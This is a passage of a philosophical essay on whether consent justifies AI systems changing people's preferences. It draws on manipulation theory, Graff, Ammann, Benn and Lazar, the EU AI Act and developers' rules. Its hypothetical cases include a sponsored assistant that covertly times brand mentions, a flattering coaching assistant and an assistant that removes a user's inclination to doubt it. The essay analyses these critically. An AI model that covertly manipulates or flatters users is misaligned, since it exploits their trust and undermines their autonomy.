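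A therapist can also go beyond what her patient agreed to. Suppose he agrees to let her influence him and choose the questions so that he can get over his fear of dogs, but she decides that he should leave his wife and begins to ask mostly about the couple's quarrels. Massimo Renzo's explanation of why manipulation is wrong fits this case well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that a manipulator, even one who is trying to help, uses a person's own ability to act on reasons to impose an end on that person.

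People also steer themselves. A woman who is always late sets her watch ten minutes fast and hopes to forget she did it. She is trying to give herself a false belief by hidden means, and she chose the method only because it works. She would be right to object if a colleague had secretly changed her watch, but it would be strange for her to object to her own trick. Another woman sets her phone to show her a photo of the finish line from her first race at seven every Saturday morning, when she knows she will want to stay in bed.

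These cases suggest that an influence doesn't wrong a person just because it bypasses her reasoning. It matters more whose aim the influence serves, and whether she would accept the method. Suppose the woman with the photo lets an assistant choose the Saturday messages, and it finds that "You've put on weight" gets her out of bed more reliably. The assistant is then pursuing her aim by a method she would reject. Klenk (2025) says in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that ethical problems remain if the process bypasses reasoning or consent, even when the goal is desirable. This seems right about consent, but the case of the smoker and her hypnotist suggests it is too strong about reasoning.

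### Influence that nobody intends

Noggle's account requires the manipulator to intend the influence, and Graff reads the hidden-influence account as requiring an intention to hide it. Requiring intention makes sense for people and explains why Brandon does not manipulate Alice, but the requirement is harder to apply to a system that has learned from data which posts make people click.

Graff considers who might have the intention. The company might, but philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for them to be good evidence. Some critics have quoted Google's advice to "consider multiple monetization models", but this doesn't show how Google intends to influence anyone. An employee might have the intention, but perhaps no employee could have foreseen the result from their own part of the system. Whether the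 software can intend anything is very controversial.

This problem affects the feed more than the sponsored assistant. Nobody at the feed company meant to turn readers into viewers, whereas the coffee company did mean to make people like its brand, even if nobody there thought of the fourth step of a recipe.

One response is to appeal to functions instead of intentions. *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of someone who shouts "Hold the door!" The shout is not accidental, because the speaker wants to affect what someone does. The post suggests that much online influence is also not accidental, because its function is to affect people, even if nobody intends the particular effect. Pepp and colleagues give a similar account.

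Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex learning algorithm produced a particular output. But we can know that training favours whatever makes people click, just as we can know that a moth is brown because brown moths are harder to see, without tracing the life of every ancestor. It is much harder to know whether a clip gets clicks by bypassing people's reasoning or by being good, and the account depends on that difference.

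Klenk prefers to start with the person being manipulated. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. If Iago were a robot, his effect on Othello's beliefs would be the same. Drawing on Enoch, Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Like Enoch's account, this has a drawback for a critic of the feed, who must first find the injustice.

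### Graff's argument from the risk to autonomy

Graff suggests that we stop asking whether anyone manipulates users and look at what the influence may do to them. His argument is about social media and goes roughly as follows:

1. To live autonomously, a person must be able to act on good reasons often enough.
2. Her decisions must also fit her commitments and plans often enough.
3. Algorithms that select posts to hold users' attention or win clicks predictably risk weakening both.
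4. The companies that use these algorithms could avoid creating the risk.
5. It is pro tanto wrong to influence people in a way that predictably puts their autonomy at risk, if one could refrain.
6. So this use of algorithms is pro tanto wrong.

Premise 1 is about reasons that really count in favour of an action. If a dentist can cure your toothache, you have a reason to visit her even if you don't know it. If you go because you think she can cure it, but she can't, you are mistaken about having a good reason to go.

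Good reasons often leave several options open, which is why Graff adds premise 2. Alice could spend her evenings well in many ways. Her decision to learn French gives French an importance for her on later evenings that it would not otherwise have. Missing one evening for a concert hardly matters. But if the feed draws her away week after week, how she spends her evenings no longer reflects anything she decided. Graff allows that she may change her plans, but she should do so knowingly.

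In support of premise 3, Graff points out that training rewards a click whether or not the user had a good reason for it. The software can also detect moods from signs that most people would miss, such as how someone moves a cursor. It can then wait until the user is in a receptive mood, or learn to bring one about. In 2017 *The Australian* reported that, according to a leaked document, Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target adverts.

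This premise needs more evidence than Graff gives it. He acknowledges that his examples are mostly illustrations and that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive, but argues that he only has to show a risk. If an employer exposes a worker to asbestos, we can blame the employer without proving that the exposure caused the worker's cancer. That is true, but we blame the employer because we already know that asbestos causes cancer. The experiments on X and on warm chatbots show that such systems can change people's opinions and attachments, but not that they make people worse at acting on reasons or keeping to their plans.

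Critics also point out that accidental influences, such as hunger while shopping, often lead people away from good reasons anyway. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that companies do wrong only if they are likely to leave users substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

Graff thinks explanations like Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature could help people act on good reasons. Suppose the feed showed Alice a message saying that she seemed to want livelier evenings, and she agreed on reflection. She would then have a good reason to go to the concert. But she still wouldn't be learning French, so the explanation does less to protect her plans.

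The feed user's change fits this second worry better than the first. She has a good reason to watch a clip if it is funny. But if she thought of herself as a reader and never decided to stop being one, how she spends her evenings no longer fits a commitment she still has.

### Whether the risk is an objection apart from harm

Graff calls the wrong a form of negligence, "the preventable risking of harm", where the harm is to autonomy. He compares it to the negligence of a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants. So it is disputable whether his objection applies to harmless acts. If losing autonomy makes people worse off, his argument counts against premise 2 of the consent argument by showing that the change may not be harmless. If it doesn't, we need another explanation of why nobody should put autonomy at risk. Graff does not choose between these options. He leaves open whether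 autonomy is valuable in itself or only as a means to other things, and says he uses "harm" in a broad sense that suits either view.

His argument does cover users who come to no harm. Suppose Alice keeps up her French despite the feed. The company still exposed her to the risk, just as a negligent landlord endangers tenants who are out when the roof falls in. The landlord wrongs those tenants without injuring them, but we can explain why only by referring to the injuries they might have suffered.

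People can also consent to risks. A climber who hires a guide accepts that she may fall, and the guide does not wrong her by taking her up the mountain. Graff's argument does not show that a user who knows about a risk to her autonomy can't accept it in the same way. The argument is therefore strongest against companies that never told their users about the risk.

### Self-determined change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. Because the change also alters the standard for judging it, she looks at how the change came about, comparing several people who come to love jazz.

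Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends weeks listening attentively and eventually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but something is wrong with how Elsa came to love it. Ammann suggests the difference lies in self-determination. Daniel undertook the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it whenever he liked.

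Ammann finds the case of Finley harder. A recommender system showed Finley a lot of videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley was obsessed. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the system served the company's commercial interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But the platform did nothing as bad to Finley as the cult did to Elsa. Ammann concludes that the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The feed user's case is much like Finley's, and the runner's is like Daniel's.

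Ammann offers her proposal only as a starting point and says she still has to test it on parenting and education. Small children can't stop their upbringing, but few people would call every change it makes in them illegitimate.

People who commented on her proposal raised other difficulties, one of which concerned drugs. Heroin changes what people want by acting directly on the brain, but antidepressants act on the brain too, so this may not be what is wrong with heroin. Perhaps the difference is that patients take antidepressants voluntarily. But suppose that one patient has a freak reaction and develops schizophrenia. We would still hesitate to call the change in him legitimate, even though he took the pills voluntarily.

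The same commenter imagined a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one per cent more like a mass murderer. Each pill also makes the person more willing to take the next. Someone could choose every pill freely and still become a person who would have horrified them at the start. Similarly, the feed user was free to leave while the share of clips gradually rose.

Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might have good reason to cross, but Ammann's test counts against the crossing because the walker can't halt it. Ammann found the example appealing but preferred to keep the test, since she would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones. Her caution seems wise when someone else is directing the change. But if the walker has chosen the bridge herself and knows she can't turn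 back, her freedom to refuse at the start may be enough, as it is for a patient who accepts an anaesthetic.

### The liberty to accept influence

The strongest reply to all these views is that running your own life includes deciding who may influence you. People join monasteries and armies, hire coaches, and move to countries whose customs will change them. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, denying that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Her main example, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation. If a woman wants an assistant to shape her tastes and we tell her that this would be bad for her autonomy, we are overruling a decision about her own life to protect her right to make such decisions.

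Accepting influence can also help people act effectively. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Philipp Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people who refuse help from AI may be unable to cope with their choices as life gets more complicated, while those who accept it may find that their priorities come less and less from themselves. He calls the second danger "autocomplete for life". But a mother who lets an assistant choose the evening's music so that she has more time with her children has hardly lost control of her life.

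The reply works well for a single change that someone chooses. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to make him love opera, using any tricks that work. If it succeeds, he can still reconsider his new taste. He may notice that he can't afford holidays because he spends so much on tickets, or listen to a friend's criticism of the plots, and then ask the assistant to help him love something less expensive.

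Suppose instead that he lets the assistant shape all his tastes permanently, like the user who asked to want whatever her assistant recommended, and also asks it to remove any inclination to doubt it. Ten years later he is content. He may have reasons to change course, but the assistant stopped mentioning such reasons long ago and he has lost the habit of looking for them. In Pettigrew's terms, he no longer has the resources to decide what to want.

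Unlike the request about opera, this one would leave him less able to run his own life. Anyone who defends it by appealing to the value of running one's own life has to explain why that value supports giving up the ability to do so, which is the difficulty Mill saw in the slavery contract. Accepting such a loss can still be permissible. A patient may agree to brain surgery that will blunt his judgement if the tumour would otherwise kill him. But the loss still counts against the surgery, and the surgeon should avoid causing it if he can, even if the patient has consented.

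The assistant's conduct towards the contented man may therefore be a pro tanto wrong that his consent does not cancel, even if his life goes as well as it would have otherwise. A defender of the consent argument could reply that losing the ability to revise his preferences is itself a harm, or that his consent lapsed when he could no longer withdraw it. Either reply saves premise 1, but it also implies that the change fails one of the argument's conditions, so the argument does not show that the change is permissible.

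Hardly anyone will make such a request, but people might reach the same position gradually. Koralus worries about nudges on the scale that AI makes possible. A single nudge, such as a form that enrols employees in a pension unless they opt out, barely affects anyone's autonomy, but an assistant could nudge someone in nearly every choice she makes. Klenk adds that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose their capacity for independent judgement.

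How far this would go is uncertain. Koralus notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. An assistant that knows one person well may have more influence than a standard form, but that is a conjecture. Koralus would prefer assistants that ask questions and encourage people to inquire for themselves. An assistant that asked the opera lover what he would miss if he gave up opera would also influence him, but it would give him practice in reconsidering his preferences.

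### The user's own project or someone else's

When the runner's assistant calls her third slow jog "brilliant", it is exaggerating, perhaps because exaggeration works. On Klenk's account, this is slightly manipulative. But the aim is hers, as it was for the smoker who hired the hypnotist, and her consent makes the influence part of her own project. She can also use that aim to judge methods she hadn't thought of when she asked. If she finds the praise silly, she can tell the assistant to stop.

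The coffee drinker who agrees to a sponsored assistant is more like the smoker who accepts a craving for gum in return for a cheaper session. She lets the company pursue its own project and gets an assistant in exchange. People can give this kind of permission, but it covers less than the runner's request does. The runner's request covers a beginners' group she had never heard of, because the group helps her enjoy running. The coffee drinker has no comparable aim that would extend her permission to things she didn't specifically agree to. If she agreed to mentions of a sponsor's coffee, she didn't necessarily agree to mentions timed for when she isn't paying attention.

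If the company also explained the timing and she still agreed, little of the objection would remain. The assistant would be careless about her reasons, but she has hardly any reasons for preferring one brand of coffee to another. That carelessness would matter far more if the sponsor were a political party or a moneylender. In the original sponsor case, where the terms mentioned only "personalised suggestions", the company probably manipulated her according to all four accounts of manipulation, and did so without her permission.

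Nobody planned the change in the feed user's tastes. She wanted something to read, the company wanted her to keep opening posts, and her taste for clips was a by-product. Her consent can't make the change part of her own plans, because she had no plan to change. At most, it permits the company to risk changing her tastes, as a climber permits her guide to take her up a mountain despite the danger.

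A user might agree in January to a feed that ranks posts by how likely she is to open them, and by the end of the year prefer clips to articles. How much her consent excuses depends on how the feed changed her. If she could go back to articles whenever she saw a reason to, she can still reconsider her new taste. If she can no longer concentrate long enough to finish an article, she has lost part of what she would need to compare the two, and her agreement did not give the company permission for that.

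## Other people's claims, company power and the law

The runner now leaves the house at eight every Sunday, and her partner eats breakfast alone. Her consent to the change doesn't release the assistant's maker from any obligation it may have to him, because she couldn't consent on his behalf.

It probably owed him nothing. He had no right to have her keep finding running dull, and a friend who got her into running wouldn't have needed his permission. But the consent argument requires that the change harm *no one*. His Sundays would have been better without the change, so on the ordinary definition of harm it has harmed him a little, and the argument, read strictly, doesn't cover even the running case.

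A defender can amend the argument to count only harms that people have a claim to be spared. We already think this way when a baker opens across the road from another and takes some of his customers. The first baker is worse off, but he had no claim to keep them. But the defender then can't show that a change is permissible just by measuring how everyone's life went, and also has to say what people owe each other.

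A child has stronger claims than a partner at breakfast. If the feed user used to read to her six-year-old son every night, but by December she hands him a tablet while she watches clips, he still has a claim to her attention, even if she is content with the change. She is more to blame than the company, just as a father who drinks too much is more to blame than the brewery. But if the company knew that its feed was taking over parents' evenings and carried on anyway, it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that the parents had agreed.

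### Small changes and a shared loss

Some losses come from many changes at once. Suppose a magazine has 10,000 subscribers and needs 8,000 to survive. A feed gives 3,000 of them a taste for clips, and they cancel. All 3,000 are content, but the magazine closes, and the other 7,000 lose a magazine they loved. No single cancellation closed it, because it would also have closed with 7,001 subscribers.

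This is a harm objection after all, if we look at what the company did rather than at each user's change separately. The magazine would have survived without the company's ranking, so the ranking made the remaining readers worse off. The 3,000 who left could consent to changes in their own tastes, but they couldn't consent to the loss of the magazine on behalf of the remaining readers.

The case is harder with several companies. If four feeds each draw 1,000 subscribers away from the magazine, 6,000 remain. If any one company had held back, 7,000 would have remained, and the magazine would still have closed. So no single company made the readers worse off than they would have been without it, although the four together did. A test applied to one company at a time would miss the loss, and a rule that binds all four may be the only way to prevent it.

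Not every shared loss is a wrong. If the 3,000 had left for a better magazine, few people would think the others had a complaint, since readers have no right to one another's subscriptions. But people do have a claim to a fair election. Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B by 5,050,000 votes to 4,950,000, but a system secretly designed to help B wins over 1 per cent of A's supporters. That moves 50,500 votes, and B wins by 1,000, even though each of A's supporters had only a 1 per cent chance of changing her vote. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, call this "stochastic manipulation", influence that is unlikely to change any particular person but has a real effect on the group.

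Tastes and political values might also converge because millions of people accept the same system. If everyone comes to prefer clips, nobody will miss the magazine, but people who want to reconsider their tastes will have fewer examples of other ways to live, and their children will have fewer still. Mill valued "experiments in living" partly because people learn from such examples. If losing them leaves people worse off, that is another harm, but otherwise Feinberg would say that nobody has a grievance. Feeds may not make people more alike, though, because personalisation can also drive them apart. A feed could do both by giving everyone clips but showing each person different ones.

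### Could the public consent?

No user can consent for everyone else, so we might ask everyone. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to derive a society's consent from its members' consent. Each voter ranks the options and reports which ones she accepts. The simplest rule passes any option that a fixed share of voters accepts, but it can leave a minority with an option it finds intolerable.

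To prevent this, they define a veto. A group that makes up a fraction *s* of the voters can block an option if none of its members accepts that option and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the options to it. Suppose 100 people vote on four designs for a feed. Seventy accept the one with the most clips, while the other 30 reject it and rank it last. That design would pass a 60 per cent threshold, but the 30 can block it because they prefer the other three designs, which are 75 per cent of the options and so more than the required 70 per cent. A group of 25 could not block it, because they would have to prefer *more* than 75 per cent of the designs to it.

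This is a promising way to protect minorities, but somebody still has to decide who votes and when. The runner's partner and the magazine's readers might not use the system. A vote in December would also count tastes that the feed had shaped over a year.

### Benn and Lazar on automated influence

Benn and Lazar's term "automated influence" means using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions intended to change their behaviour. Critics usually object that a company invades the individual user's privacy, or exploits or manipulates that user. Benn and Lazar argue that each of these objections is stronger when directed at the social structure that all the separate transactions between companies and users create.

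Benn and Lazar begin with privacy. A company may learn from some users that certain listening and browsing habits correlate with being gay, and then infer the sexuality of a user who never revealed it. They doubt that the inference wrongs him, because they see nothing wrong with drawing a warranted conclusion from facts one may legitimately know. They worry more that other people's choices undercut his. A company may need full data from only a fifth of its users to make good predictions about the rest. Once that many have agreed, sharing as little as possible gains him almost nothing, and his only real alternative is to stay off the internet. They conclude that such a choice can't produce morally effective consent. Similarly, the runner's conversations could help train the model that determines when to mention coffee to someone else.

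The complaint of exploitation seems stronger for users as a group than for any one user, whose data is worth almost nothing and who gets a free service in return. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a valuable jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates. A collector who buys a full set and does the hard work of assembling it hasn't obviously cheated anyone. But users together supply something very valuable, and because they can't bargain together, the companies alone decide what to do with the wealth, knowledge and power it brings. Benn and Lazar say that during the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health in using location data, and that elected officials should have made that decision.

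Their argument about manipulation follows the same pattern. They think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to choose something much worse. Online advertising rarely changes a given person's mind, and often only her choice of product is at stake. But a few people who can shift a whole population by one or two per cent have a disturbing amount of power over it. Even the suspicion of such influence does damage, because if you believe that an algorithm has programmed your political opponents, you have little reason to listen to them.

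Benn and Lazar wrote in 2021, and their evidence on individuals comes mostly from advertising. Conversational assistants may be more persuasive, as the small Hong Kong study suggests. If further work confirms this, individual users will have a stronger complaint than Benn and Lazar allow, and the structural objection will be no weaker.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the main problem is one of legitimacy, meaning what gives someone the right to exercise power over others. A private company can only appeal to the consent of the people it affects. But each user consents only for herself, while the company's power comes from all the agreements together and extends to people who never signed one. Benn and Lazar admit they have no good remedy. Making platforms promote reliable information would give the platforms even more power, and Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to our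 digital lives would be worse still.

This objection applies to the whole practice more than to any one change. The coffee drinker's new taste adds almost nothing to the company's power. If she had agreed to everything, including the timing of the mentions, we could accept that the company did not wrong her and still object to its running the same system on 50 million people. The objection would remain even if all of them agreed.

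### The power to reshape desires

Pettit argued that a slave lives at his master's mercy even if the master is kind. Political philosophers call this domination, which roughly means being subject to a power that another person can use as he pleases. Suppose a company's assistant could give any user any desire, but the company used this power only to make people enjoy vegetables. Its users would be healthier, but what they wanted next year would still depend on its managers. In one way they would be worse off than the slave, because the company could also remove any wish they had to complain.

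Benn and Lazar describe a milder but real power. The founder of Uber used to show off "God View", a display of where everyone using an Uber was. They find the display troubling even before anyone uses it to follow a particular passenger, because people who can see so much about others no longer relate to them as equals.

As with the kind master, part of the worry is about the future, since the company's next managers might promote gambling instead of vegetables. But even if we knew that no manager would ever misuse the power, the users' characters would still depend on the managers' goodwill. That seems bad in itself, though it is hard to say how bad, because we never know that someone will not misuse power.

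No company has this much power today. The warm chatbots in Kirk's trial and the algorithm on X had only modest effects, so the objection applies to existing companies only to a degree. It becomes more serious as one system advises a person on more parts of her life and nobody outside the company can check what it does. We accept a surgeon's power over an unconscious patient partly because the patient agreed to it, but also because a hospital and a court can hold the surgeon to account afterwards.

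### Competition, exit and systems that users control

Competition does little to protect the coffee drinker while she doesn't know about the sponsor. A defender of the market will say she isn't at the company's mercy, because she could change assistants in an afternoon, but a rival can't win her over by offering to stop something she hasn't noticed. Disclosure would help, because a company with an unsponsored assistant could then advertise the difference. But if every assistant had sponsors, she could only choose which sponsored assistant shaped her taste.

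Competition protects other people even less. It would not save the magazine, because with four feeds no single company's restraint is enough. Leaving protects only the person who leaves, and even someone who deletes every app still lives under the government that other people elected partly because of their feeds.

Another answer is to give users systems that nobody else can steer. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) defends an AI adviser that, once paired with a user, takes in only what she tells it and the data she gives it, so a coffee company could not influence it. The designers would still have to supply some basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how a person's values change, and Lang suggests that they might need to disclose these. The assumptions about how values change could matter a great deal. An adviser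 would have encouraged the runner if it treated new tastes as growth, but might have dissuaded her if it treated them as lapses.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that such an adviser could overpower its user in an argument. If she says she no longer wants something, it can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently. Lang replies that the user should also find it hard to resist 30 friends and relatives who brought the same evidence. This is a fair answer if the evidence is complete. But she can question the friends separately, and one of them may disagree, whereas the adviser keeps the record and chooses what to cite from it.

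Lang also concedes that it is hard to verify that an adviser isn't secretly serving someone else's values. This is the central difficulty for the coffee drinker, because her sponsored assistant also appeared to work only for her. An outside auditor might be able to check whose values an assistant serves when she can't.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues propose in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* that language model agents choose the content in users' feeds in a way that better respects their privacy and autonomy. But someone has to pay for such systems. Benn and Lazar note that free services are open to people with little money. If loyal assistants cost money and sponsored ones are free, the poorest users will be the most exposed to sponsors.

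### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Law can protect people who don't know that they need protection. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two conditions are met. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user, another person or a group, so harm to others counts even if the user agreed. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

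The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. It describes the guidelines as non-binding in its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission says the ban does not cover this chatbot because the discomfort of stopping is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

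Consent matters earlier, when the Commission asks whether a practice is manipulative. It says a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language faster is not manipulative if it discloses this and its users freely agree. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts lawful medical treatment under certain conditions. The Commission's example is psychological treatment of a mental disease with the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative.

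The runner's assistant is clearly lawful under this article, since it resembles the smoking chatbot and hides less. The feed is probably lawful too, because ranking posts by likely clicks is not obviously a manipulative technique, and a contented move to clips is not significant harm. A user whose compulsive scrolling had ruined her health would have a stronger case against it. The feed's effects were unplanned, but that does not make it lawful. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators widened the original proposal to cover systems that merely have the effect of changing behaviour. The Commission adds that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training even if nobody wants it to.

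The coffee drinker has the strongest moral complaint of the three, but the ban doesn't help her. The hidden timing of the brand's appearances resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But the ban requires significant harm, and she pays no more than before for coffee that is just as good. She may do better under EU consumer law, which has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, and concealing a sponsor seems a plausible example.

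The magazine's readers would also get little help. The Commission considers a harm's scale and cumulative effects, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so a small loss spread over millions of people would probably not qualify.

The coffee company may still have done something wrong. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they interfere so much with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those are good reasons to be careful about punishment, but they don't affect whether she has a complaint. The Commission also says the ban is meant to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools", and a company can use someone as a tool without doing her significant harm.

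A newer EU ban gives consent a more central role. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, legislators voted in July 2026 to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The person in the picture has to consent, so the user who asks for the picture can't authorise it. None of the three cases involves such images, but the ban follows the same principle as the case of the runner's partner, that nobody can give away another person's claim.

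### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires that users be given a choice, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Under Article 38, very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as her interests.

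If the feed user's app is that large, she could switch to such a version. But the company may leave the personalised version as the default, and most of the people in the X experiment were on the default feed. A feed without profiling could also show everyone whatever is most popular, which might be clips, instead of showing posts in chronological order.

The article would do little in the other two cases. A personalised assistant may not count as a recommender system on a very large platform, and even if it did, the runner would keep the personalised version. The coffee company could still put its brand into every user's curry recipe without profiling anyone.

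### Developers' own rules

Some developers have set rules against manipulation that apply whether or not it causes harm. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, forbids an assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

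The runner's assistant would pass under both documents, because it openly pursues an aim that she gave it. Its praise for her third slow jog is more doubtful, since both companies also tell their models not to flatter users. The sponsored assistant fails Anthropic's test, because the company behind it relied on the coffee drinker not noticing when and why the brand came up. OpenAI's wording is more open to argument, because that company could say the agenda was the sponsor's, not the assistant's, although the assistant did conceal a relevant fact. Neither document covers the feed, because it ranks posts and doesn't converse with anyone.

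Such rules are stricter than Article 5(1)(a) but less secure. The company that writes them can change them, and its training may not produce the conduct they describe, as Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model suggests. Users who rely on these rules still depend on the company's goodwill, unless someone outside the company can check whether it follows them.
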